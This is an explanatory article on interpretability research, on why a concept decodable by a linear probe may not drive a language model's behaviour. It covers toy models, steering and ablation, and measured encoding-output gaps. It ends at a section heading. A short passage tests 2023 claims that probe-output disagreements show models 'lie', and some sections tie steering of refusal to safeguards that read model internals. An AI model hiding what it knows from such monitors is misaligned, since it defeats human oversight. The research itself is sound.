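# Multiple representations of the same concept in neural networks, and why one of them may not drive behaviour

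## Representations, and what it means for a network to use one

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the form of the arithmetic, and training sets the numbers in it. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and compute how likely each possible word is to come next. Along the way they produce many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers study what information these numbers carry and how they lead to the output. Much of this work looks for representations, which are patterns in the intermediate numbers that correspond to a concept, such as a noun being plural or a request being harmful.

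Researchers looking for a concept in a network often find several patterns that represent it at once, and a particular behaviour may depend on only some of them. A researcher can therefore predict the concept from one pattern almost without error, then alter that pattern and see no change in the behaviour. This matters for AI safety because some proposed safeguards work by reading or editing a model's internal state.

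### Layers, tokens and directions

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how a transformer processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their results to the existing vector. The running vector at a token position, called the residual stream, is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Since every layer takes its input from this running sum, a layer can compute a new version of a concept without removing an older one.

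An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanked-out words, each activation has 768 numbers, and there are 12 layers. BERT is a useful running example because Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, traced a simple concept through it, namely whether a word is singular or plural. They tested subject–verb agreement. Given "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", the model succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". To do this reliably, it has to use the grammatical number of "boy" rather than that of the nearer noun, "keys".

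An activation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space. If the activations of plural nouns lie further along some line than those of singular nouns, position along that line measures grammatical number. Researchers look for directions because a single coordinate of an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts. This may happen because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings; other representations are curved, or spread over several dimensions that interact.

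### Reading a concept, and testing whether it matters

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a concept from activations. To probe for number, the researcher collects activations at noun positions, labels each as singular or plural, and fits a weight to each of the 768 coordinates. The weights define a direction. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the concept is decodable at that layer and position. Lasri and colleagues found that number was almost perfectly decodable from nouns and visible verbs at every layer of BERT. At the position of a blanked-out verb, number was not decodable at the start, and the information built up over about seven layers as it arrived from the rest of the sentence.

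A probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. The standard check is a control task, in which the researcher gives words random labels and trains a second probe on them. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds the random-label score counts in the probe's favour.

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation on singular nouns from the average on plural nouns, which is called the difference in means.

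Neither method touches the network's computation. To learn whether the output depends on a direction, the researcher has to change the activation while the model runs. Steering means adding a chosen vector. One might add the plural direction at "boy" and see whether "go" becomes more likely than "goes". Ablation removes a direction w from an activation h by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

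h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

After this step, every activation has position zero along w. One round seldom removes a concept completely, so Lasri and colleagues fitted a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could recover grammatical number. BERT's agreement accuracy then fell, most of all at the layers where the intervention permanently destroyed information, which is evidence that BERT uses what was removed.

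Patching replaces part of one input's activation with the matching part from another. A researcher runs "The boys that hold the keys", saves the activation at "boys", and inserts it at "boy" during a run on the singular sentence. If the model now favours the plural "go", the inserted vector carried number in a form that later layers use. Researchers can also patch only the component along a single direction, which tests that direction more precisely.

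Probes and differences in means require the researcher to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and is trained to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. The researcher then works out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it, and might find one that responds to plural nouns. Each feature is a candidate representation and needs the same steering or ablation tests as any other direction.

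Here, a representation is used for a behaviour if changing it alters that behaviour. A downstream reader of a direction is a later component whose output depends on that direction. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formally distinguishes use from encoding and decodability. An activation encodes a concept if the two share any appreciable statistical information. Whether the concept is decodable also depends on the kind of classifier allowed, since a nonlinear classifier may succeed where a linear one fails. Use depends on how the output changes under intervention, and the paper includes a proposition that decodability does not imply use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already shown this experimentally, using probes to recover linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task.

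### One hypothesis, three claims

The hypothesis is that a network can hold one concept in several representations, and that a given behaviour can depend on some of these and not on others. Discussions of it tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The concept is decodable in several places.
2. Several of those places affect the output.
3. Different behaviours depend on different ones.

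A concept is almost certain to be decodable from several places in a network. Lasri and colleagues cite a result that, under a weak assumption, a model's activations contain as much information as the sentence that produced them. Anything a reader could work out from the sentence is therefore present in the activations in some form, and often in many forms.

To show that several places in a network affect its output, one has to intervene at each of them. Lasri and colleagues did this in BERT. They found separate directions for grammatical number in nouns and in verbs, which were nearly at right angles in the later layers and somewhat opposed in the first six. Erasing the noun encoding at the noun damaged agreement, but erasing the verb encoding there did not, and neither did erasing the noun encoding at the masked verb. A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together also reached near-perfect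 accuracy, yet removing what it found was disruptive at the noun but had little effect at the verb. Someone relying on that probe alone would have reported a single representation of number.

These encodings are more like stages of one process than separate copies. Intervening at the noun harmed performance only up to the eighth layer, and intervening at the verb did so only after the ninth. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number information passes from the noun to the verb between the third layer and the eighth. Some of it passes through other words. Accuracy dropped by about 10% when they cut the verb's attention to the noun, and by up to 40% when they cut every word's attention to the noun. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only structure through which the model represents refusal.

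The boldest claim is that different behaviours depend on different representations. The agreement study can't test this because it covered only one behaviour. A test has to compare two or more behaviours under the same intervention, and the result can count against the claim. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) studied a model that takes both images and text, using pictures of 50 national flags and asking for the country's name, capital, currency code, calling code and so on. The same concept directions influenced the answers across these tasks. So a network may well have one widely shared representation of a concept, but this needs to be checked case by case.

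### A toy model with two copies

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how a nearly perfect probe can go with a nearly useless intervention. Let a concept c be +1 or −1, equally often. The activation has two coordinates, and each carries c plus independent random noise from a bell curve:

x₁ = c + noise with standard deviation 0.25

x₂ = c + noise with standard deviation 1.0

The output is +1 when x₂ is positive and −1 when x₂ is negative, regardless of x₁. It is correct whenever the noise doesn't flip the sign of x₂, which is 84.1% of the time.

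Suppose we now train a linear probe for c. The best weights are proportional to the signal in each coordinate divided by the noise variance, which gives 1/0.0625 = 16 for x₁ and 1/1 = 1 for x₂. With these weights, the probe is right 99.998% of the time, far more often than the network's own output. But its direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.998, 0.062), which is almost entirely along x₁, the coordinate that the output does not depend on.

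Ablating that direction leaves the second coordinate proportional to 16x₂ − x₁. This weakens the copy of c in x₂ by a sixteenth and barely changes the noise, so the output is still right 82.6% of the time. Steering also has little effect on the output. Subtracting a step of length 2 along the probe direction from inputs with c = +1 flips the probe's answer to −1 in more than 99.9% of cases. But it moves the second coordinate by only 0.12, and the output remains +1 in 80.9% of cases, compared with 84.1% before. Moving x₂ from its average under c = +1 to its average under c = −1 would take a step of length 32, which would move x₁ by sixteen times the normal gap between its two values.

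The same sums for other directions show how much depends on the choice:

| Direction | Accuracy of reading c along it | Output accuracy after ablating it | Movement of x₂ for a step of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe (16, 1) | 99.998% | 82.6% | 0.12 |
| First coordinate (1, 0) | 99.997% | 84.1% | 0 |
| Difference in means (1, 1) | 97.4% | 50% | 1.41 |
| Second coordinate (0, 1) | 84.1% | 50% | 2 |

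Here the direction that predicts c least accurately has the most control over the output. A probe is trained only for accuracy, so it puts most of its weight on the least noisy copy, which may not be the one the network uses. The difference in means gives both copies equal weight because c shifts both by the same amount, and ablating it brings the output down to chance. A researcher might conclude from this that the whole direction drives the output, even though half of it lies along a coordinate that has no effect.

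c is decodable in two places, but only one of them affects the output. We can make different behaviours depend on different copies by adding a second output that depends only on x₁ and reports the value of c, while the original output chooses an action. A step of length 2 against the probe direction then reverses the report almost every time but barely changes the action.

The toy model proves that this can happen, but not how often it happens in trained networks. There is some reason to expect trained networks to use a clean copy of a useful concept, because training rewards accurate outputs and leaving the copy unused would waste it. Probe directions are sometimes used. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes other researchers' work on Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A linear probe could decode from the model's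 activations which squares belonged to which player. When the researchers steered the activations along the probe's direction to flip a square from one player to the other, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

### The same distinction in neuroscience and philosophy

Neuroscientists met this problem when they began to train linear classifiers on brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) used the name "decoder's dictum" for the inference that if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argued that the dictum is false. Its defenders had relied on the claim that a linear classifier is only about as powerful as a neuron that adds up its inputs. Ritchie and colleagues replied that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any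 difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their best example resembles the toy model. Classifiers decoded the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. The parallel is imperfect, since a scanner averages over many thousands of neurons and the difference in accuracy may reflect what survives the averaging. Someone studying an artificial network can record every number exactly, but a classifier trained on those numbers can still exploit differences that the network doesn't use.

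De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that a decoding result leaves out the receiver. In their thermostat example, if the heater is on whenever current flows in the wire, the presence of current is the signal. If each pulse instead switches the heater on or off, the same current means something different, and measuring the wire alone could not show which arrangement holds. They argue that most brain imaging treats the experimenter as the receiver, when researchers should ask what the rest of the cortex can receive. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) include the receiver in their definition of representation, in which activity represents something if its function is to convey information about it to downstream regions that use that information to produce successful behaviour.

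Philosophers writing about language models have set similar conditions. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A probe provides evidence about the first two conditions at most. An earlier account by Harding ties representation to a particular task. Yetman objects that this makes the account too narrow, since a map of Toronto should help to explain every trip across the city and not just one. The objection is a good one if the network uses the same representation of a concept for every task, but Harding's account is better if the network uses different representations for different tasks. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues for leaving that possibility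 open, since networks may contain several vehicles of representation in several formats. Mallory also holds that a relation between activations, such as the distance between them, represents a relation in the world only if some operation in the network exploits it.

Failed interventions need to be interpreted as carefully as successful probes. In Yetman's example, a grease fire and a lightning strike burn down a house at the same time. Preventing either one would not have saved the house, though both were causes. A similar case in neuroscience took years to resolve. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of the monkey brain carry signals that track decisions. But *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* recounts that silencing them had no effect when monkeys judged the direction of motion, which led researchers to question whether the area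 had any part in such judgements. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) then silenced the area in one hemisphere in each of four monkeys and found that the monkeys' decisions became biased, but that the bias faded while the neurons were still silent.

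## Measured gaps between what a model encodes and what it does

In the toy model, a probe recovered c far more often than the network's own output did. Several studies have made the same comparison in trained language models, and most report a large gap. Part of the gap often comes from how researchers measure it.

### Missed hazards in medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Doctors had judged that 144 did, for example because of a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of these (45.1%) in its replies. For each of the model's 28 layers, the researchers averaged the activations over each prompt and trained a linear probe on the averages to separate hazardous from harmless messages.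 The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 98.2%, which means it had a 98.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazardous message above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards. In Qwen, they set the 20 sparse autoencoder features most associated with hazards to the levels typical of detected hazards. They also steered activations along the direction from the average activation on missed hazards to the average on detected ones. In a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, they adjusted those concepts.

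| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 hazard features set at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, missed-to-detected direction, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, missed-to-detected direction, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
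| Qwen, missed-to-detected direction, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, missed-to-detected direction, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only strong steering helped, and even at best 76% of the misses remained. These counts exclude harmless messages, so a direction that made the model flag messages indiscriminately would look like a partial success.

The failures are weaker evidence about the probed representation than they seem, because the researchers did not steer along the probe's direction. The missed-to-detected direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless messages (1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles). The sparse autoencoder features tracked hazards, but setting random features had no effect either, so the change may have been too small to have an effect whichever features they chose.

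### Abstaining, calling tools and reasoning about causes

A 2026 experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B used 3,369 questions, about a third of which had no knowable answer. A linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds. The model declined to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether a question could be answered.

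Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied when models call a calculator or a search engine. They counted a tool as necessary if the model, working without it, got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts. Four Qwen and Llama models answered 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions with the tools available. The models called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

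Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both often worked, though the necessity probe did worse on factual questions. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token, where the model computes its next word. When the researchers traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the necessity probe was right in most mismatches between whether a tool was needed and whether the model called it. Using this probe's prediction to control tool calls cut mismatches by 35% to 77% on new questions. This shows that the decoded information is useful, but not that the model uses it, because the probe's prediction replaced the model's own decision. Some mismatches are hardly mistakes. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,526 problems that it could reliably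 solve alone, and these make up most of its mismatches on arithmetic.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds where the evidence contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Eight models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answered between 35% and 53% of 80 such questions correctly. A probe fitted only to questions that agreed with common sense was right on at least 96.9% of the questions that contradicted it, in every model. Accuracy also depended on the question's format. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 26% when asked plainly whether one thing caused another, and 99% when choosing between two lettered options that showed the causal arrow pointing each way, so the information did reach the output in the lettered format.

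Ding and Zhang also intervened at layer 27 of that model. Removing the causal direction eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's next-word probabilities on paired prompts with opposite answers, while removing a random direction did almost nothing. Pushing activations along the causal direction did not reliably change the answer. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But Qwen 2.5 7B has only 28 layers, so a replacement this late nearly copies the other question's answer and is weak evidence about how the model reaches its own.

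### Following the gap through training

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used Pythia, a family of open models with public copies saved throughout training. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting words and asked for one name's task. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy rose from 26% at the first saved copy to 97% at the last, while the model's own accuracy reached 61%. On the questions the final model got wrong, the probe was right 95% of the time. Guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 17% of the time.

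In a related set of runs, the researchers steered activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This repaired 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end, where it raised the model's overall accuracy from 32% to 75%. Steering towards a wrong answer at the end repaired only 7.7% of errors. The early results were weak partly because the probe was often wrong. At step 8,000 of 143,000, steering towards the probe's answer repaired 56 of 298 errors, while steering towards the correct answer, which the researchers supplied, repaired 239.

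Unlike the hazard study, this one found a decoded direction that could control the output. But the added vector was half as long as the activation, and adding a vector that large can change the output even if the unmodified model doesn't rely on that direction.

Later training can change the model's accuracy without a matching change in the probe's. In Olmo-3-7B, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding lowered the model's accuracy on this kind of question from 59% to 51%, with no detectable trend in the probe's accuracy. Training OLMo-2-7B on example conversations improved both.

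### Why a gap can look larger than it is

AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, while a detection rate also depends on the threshold for a yes. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the ranking is perfect but the threshold is wrong. Suppose a network always scores its first answer 0, and scores its second answer −1 when that answer is right and −2 when it is wrong. The network picks the answer with the higher score, which is always the first, so it is right half the time if each answer is correct equally often. Yet the second answer's score has an AUROC of 100%, and adding 1.5 to it would make the network choose correctly every time.

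In the study by Basu and colleagues, the probe classified 96.3% of all 400 messages correctly and the model's replies classified 70.3% correctly, a gap of 26 percentage points. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 points, but they get it by subtracting the detection rate of 45.1% from the AUROC of 98.2%, which is a different quantity.

Even that depends on how the researchers scored the replies. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A refined list of phrases raised the detection rate to 72.9%, so about half of the apparent misses may have been detections worded differently. The missed-to-detected direction came from the original labels, so it may partly separate two ways of wording the advice.

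A probe also learns from labels that the model is not given. It learns exactly what the researchers count as a hazard from hundreds of examples, while the model gets one general instruction. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked how much this matters by giving GPT2-XL, an older language model, further training on correct question–answer pairs. On two datasets, the retrained model's answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than a probe on the original model. On a third, they scored 1.7 points lower.

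Control tasks check whether a probe has learned the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random but fixed label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is a poor imitation of a language task, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has the same label everywhere in the control, which makes pure memorisation the best way to solve it.

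A shuffled-label control does not detect confounds, which are other properties that correlate with the label. Shuffling breaks the label's link with the confound as well as with the concept, so a confounded probe still beats its control. Ding and Zhang's probe beat a shuffled-label control by 30 to 36 points, but they acknowledge that their labels partly coincided with the question's format.

The hazard study has a confound of this kind. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient records. A classifier using only a message's source would get 80% right, which is better than the model's replies. The probe made only about 15 errors in 400, so it must also have separated hazardous from harmless messages among those the physician wrote. But vocabulary may have been enough for that, since the probe's AUROC was already 96.4% at layer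 0, the start of the network. The abstention experiment has a similar weakness, because its answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets and its unanswerable ones from different writers.

Better checks compare probes with classifiers that have no access to the activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness 12 to 13 points better than the probes did. *Structured but Silent* (2026) likewise compares its probes with classifiers given only the words of a query, and tests them on queries with misleading surface cues. How researchers divide their data also matters, because activations from the same chain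 of reasoning resemble each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore tests each probe only on questions absent from its training set.

Another check is to train the probe on cases the model gets right and test it on cases the model gets wrong. In the training cases, the model's judgment matches the truth, so the probe could be tracking either. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) did this with Qwen models that judged whether reasoning was valid. The probes did well on new cases of the kind they were trained on, but fell to chance or below on cases the model got wrong. A probe that tracked validity should have kept working on those too.

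### What researchers have found since 2023

Liu and colleagues tested whether disagreements between probes and outputs are a sign that models "lie", as some researchers had claimed in 2023. They used GPT2-XL and a larger model, GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, by less than 1 point in one case and more than 20 in another, but the two disagreed mostly on questions where at least one was uncertain. Only one dataset had many confident disagreements in which the probe was right, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities did better than the probe alone in four of six comparisons, which suggests that the probe and the answer drew on partly different information.

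Later work scored what a model encodes and what it outputs on the same measure, and still found gaps. *Inside-Out* (2025) ranked candidate answers to factual questions using either a probe or the model's output probabilities. The probe did better in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The size of the gap depended heavily on the model, averaging 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

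Villuri and colleagues then asked where the information is lost between the activations and the answer. They showed Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions, half valid and half made invalid by one change of meaning, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe of its activations had an AUROC of 96.4% on unfamiliar forms of argument, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUROC of 88.7%. The "yes" score was always higher, and by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold on this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

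The probe's advantage over the model's scores shrank from 7.6 points in this model to 1.0 in a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.8 in an 8-billion-parameter one. On a maze task that the smallest model could not do, both the probe and the scores stayed near chance, which is some evidence that the method doesn't produce false gaps.

Ravulapalli and Chadha made a similar comparison on the errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. They found that a decoder that used the final activation did not do detectably better than one that used the model's scores for the possible answers. This is weaker evidence, because the prompts were worded differently from the training prompts and both decoders were right less than a fifth of the time.

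These results suggest that much of what looks like hidden knowledge reaches the model's output scores and is lost only when the model turns those scores into an answer. The results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters on artificial tasks. The 2023 emphasis on uncertainty does not fit every case. Cheng and colleagues found many tool-use mismatches where the necessity probe was close to certain. In the abstention experiment, the unanswerable questions that Llama answered lay, on average, further towards the unanswerable end of the direction than those it declined.

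### Four explanations for a gap that remains

If a gap survives these checks, it has at least four possible explanations, and they predict different results when a researcher intervenes. More than one may be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Effect of changing the probed representation | What to expect when the model errs |
|---|---|---|
| A second representation drives the output | Little or none on this behaviour | The second representation has the wrong value, and correcting it corrects the answer |
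| Nothing reads the probed representation | None on any behaviour | Errors are no more common where the representation is faint |
| The signal is too weak | Strengthening it helps, and more helps more | Errors cluster where the signal is faint |
| A competing tendency wins | The output scores move, but often too little to change the answer | The scores still rank cases well, and weakening the competitor corrects the answer |

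Qwen3-0.6B is the clearest case of a competing tendency, because its scores ranked the conclusions well but a constant preference for "yes" outweighed that ranking. Ding and Zhang's result with lettered options looks similar, because changing the format made the error almost disappear. They attribute the errors to common sense, but other biases must be involved, because a model that always followed common sense would have got nearly every question wrong, and these models were right about half the time. Lettered options don't always help. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's scores ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement, which changing the threshold can't fix.

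A weak signal would explain why Basu and colleagues needed strong steering to correct a substantial number of misses. It fits poorly with the tool-use and abstention results, where probes were confident but the model acted differently. Those results don't rule out a weak signal, because a probe's confidence measures the signal along the probe's own direction. As in the toy model, that signal can be strong while the copy that affects the output is noisy.

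Results in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) might suggest that nothing in the model uses the probed representation. The researchers planted a wrong intermediate answer in arithmetic problems and trained probes on five model variants to detect it. The probes had AUROCs above 98% for detecting the planted error but about 50% for predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. When the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged an error on 32% to 39% of problems instead of 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve to match.

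However, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, so removing the error could correct few answers. The researchers also changed the text of the problem rather than the representation, and they say that establishing the representation's causal role would require patching or a similar intervention. Showing that the model does not use a representation at all would require changing it directly and checking many behaviours, since a representation with no effect on the final answer might still affect, for example, whether the model reports an error when asked.

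The tool-use study comes closest to showing a second representation. Cheng and colleagues could switch tool calls on or off by steering, and the direction that predicted calls was nearly at right angles to the one that predicted whether a tool was necessary. But the direction that predicted calls may represent the decision to call a tool, not a second representation of necessity. The same question arises for harmfulness and refusal, which models also appear to represent separately. Every model has some internal state that determines what it does next, so finding such a state doesn't establish a second representation of the concept. Researchers would also have to show that the state varies with the concept even when the action stays the same, that it has the wrong value when the model errs, and that correcting it changes the action.

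## Why a readable direction can have little effect on the output

If steering along a probe's direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, the behaviour may depend on a second representation of the concept. But steering can also fail when the network represents the concept in only one place. A probe is trained to find a direction that separates cases, and this may differ from the direction that later layers use to produce the output.

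### The separating direction and the writing direction

The toy model with two copies of a concept gave a nearly perfect probe and a nearly useless intervention. A single copy is enough to produce the same result if the noise in different coordinates is correlated. Let c be +1 or −1, and let n be random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation 1:

x₁ = c + n

x₂ = n

The second coordinate carries no information about c on its own, but the best linear probe has weights (1, −1) because x₁ − x₂ equals c exactly. Subtracting x₂ removes the noise from x₁, which raises the probe's accuracy from 84% with x₁ alone to 100%. When c changes and the noise stays the same, the activation moves along (1, 0), which we call the writing direction. This direction is 45° away from the probe's separating direction.

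Suppose a later layer computes x₁ + x₂. This sum depends on c, and its sign matches c in 69% of cases. But a step of any length along the probe's direction, (1, −1), raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, so the sum does not change. Ablating that direction also leaves the sum unchanged. A step along (1, 0) does change it. Someone who tested only the probe's direction might conclude that the model does not use this representation of c, or look for a second one that doesn't exist.

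But a later layer that computed x₁ − x₂ would respond more to a step along the probe's direction than to an equal step along the writing direction. The effect of a step depends on what later layers compute, and the probe is trained without that information.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, drew this distinction for brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, and a classifier's weights can be misleading about this because some of them only cancel noise. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, apply the idea to image-recognition networks. They start from a model in which an activation is

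x = αs + βd

Here s is the writing direction, α is how strongly the concept is present, d is a direction carrying unrelated variation, and β is the amount of that variation. A set of weights w recovers α exactly if w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, so the weights depend on the direction of the unrelated variation as well as the writing direction. In the example above, s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1).

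We can recover the writing direction s from a good probe. If z = w·x is the probe's reading, then each coordinate of s is the covariance of the matching coordinate of x with z, divided by the variance of z. In the example this gives (1, 0). The difference in means gives the same direction, because noise unrelated to the concept averages out.

Probes on language models show the same mismatch. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports that its probe weights did not in general point along the difference between the classes they separated. The researchers therefore built their intervention directions from class averages instead of probe weights.

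The difference in means also has a weakness, which is that it picks up everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six concepts this way and found that the six differences were mostly one shared direction, which the paper interprets as a signal that the prompt had been modified. This direction accounted for 68.0% of the variation in a Llama 4 model and 96.1% in Qwen3-235B. Probes for the same concepts pointed in nearly perpendicular directions because they cancelled the shared variation. That cancelling is a fault when one wants the writing direction, but here it distinguished the concepts.

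### How a step in activation space changes the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, work out how much a small step along a direction should change what a language model says. Their derivation uses these symbols:

- h is the activation, and v is the vector that the researcher adds to it.
- z is the list of logits, the scores that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary.
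- p is the list of probabilities that the model computes from the logits.
- r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. For refusal, "cannot" and "won't" might get a 1.
- J is a table of slopes. Each entry is the rate at which one token's logit changes as one coordinate of h changes.

The quantity of interest is r·p, the total probability of the concept's tokens. The derivation has four steps.

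1. Adding v changes the logits. For a small step, the change is Δz ≈ Jv.
2. Changing the logits changes the probabilities. Since probabilities must add up to 1, a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average. For token i, Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m), where m is the average change in the logits, weighted by p.
3. Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives Σ rᵢpᵢ(Δzᵢ − m). This is the covariance between r and Δz, with each token weighted by its probability.
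4. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in r·p ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity, σₚ(Jv), is how much the step spreads the logits apart, regardless of which tokens it favours. Responsiveness, σₚ(r), is how far the concept's probability can move in the given context. If the concept's tokens have total probability P, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is one half and close to zero when P is near 0 or 1. Alignment, Corrₚ(r, Jv), is whether the step favours the concept's tokens over the others.

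For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, "cannot", "sure" and "here", where only "cannot" expresses refusal. In the table's first row, their probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the step changes their logits by +0.4, −0.2 and 0. The average change weighted by probability, m, is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0, so the predicted gain for "cannot" is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The product of the three factors is also 0.08.

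| Case | Probability of "cannot" | Logit changes | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Predicted change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective step | 0.20 | +0.4, −0.2, 0 | 0.219 | 0.400 | 0.913 | +0.080 | +0.091 |
| Direction with a tenth of the capacity | 0.20 | +0.04, −0.02, 0 | 0.022 | 0.400 | 0.913 | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| Refusal unlikely in context | 0.01 | +0.4, −0.2, 0 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.447 | +0.005 | +0.006 |
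| Another token benefits more | 0.20 | +0.1, +0.4, 0 | 0.183 | 0.400 | −0.218 | −0.016 | −0.018 |

In the third row, the other two tokens share the remaining probability equally. The logits change by the same amounts as in the first row, but the probability of "cannot" rises only about a sixteenth as much. All three factors fall because each depends on p. In the last row, the step raises the logit of "cannot" but makes the word less likely, because the logit of "sure" rises more.

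### What limits steering in practice

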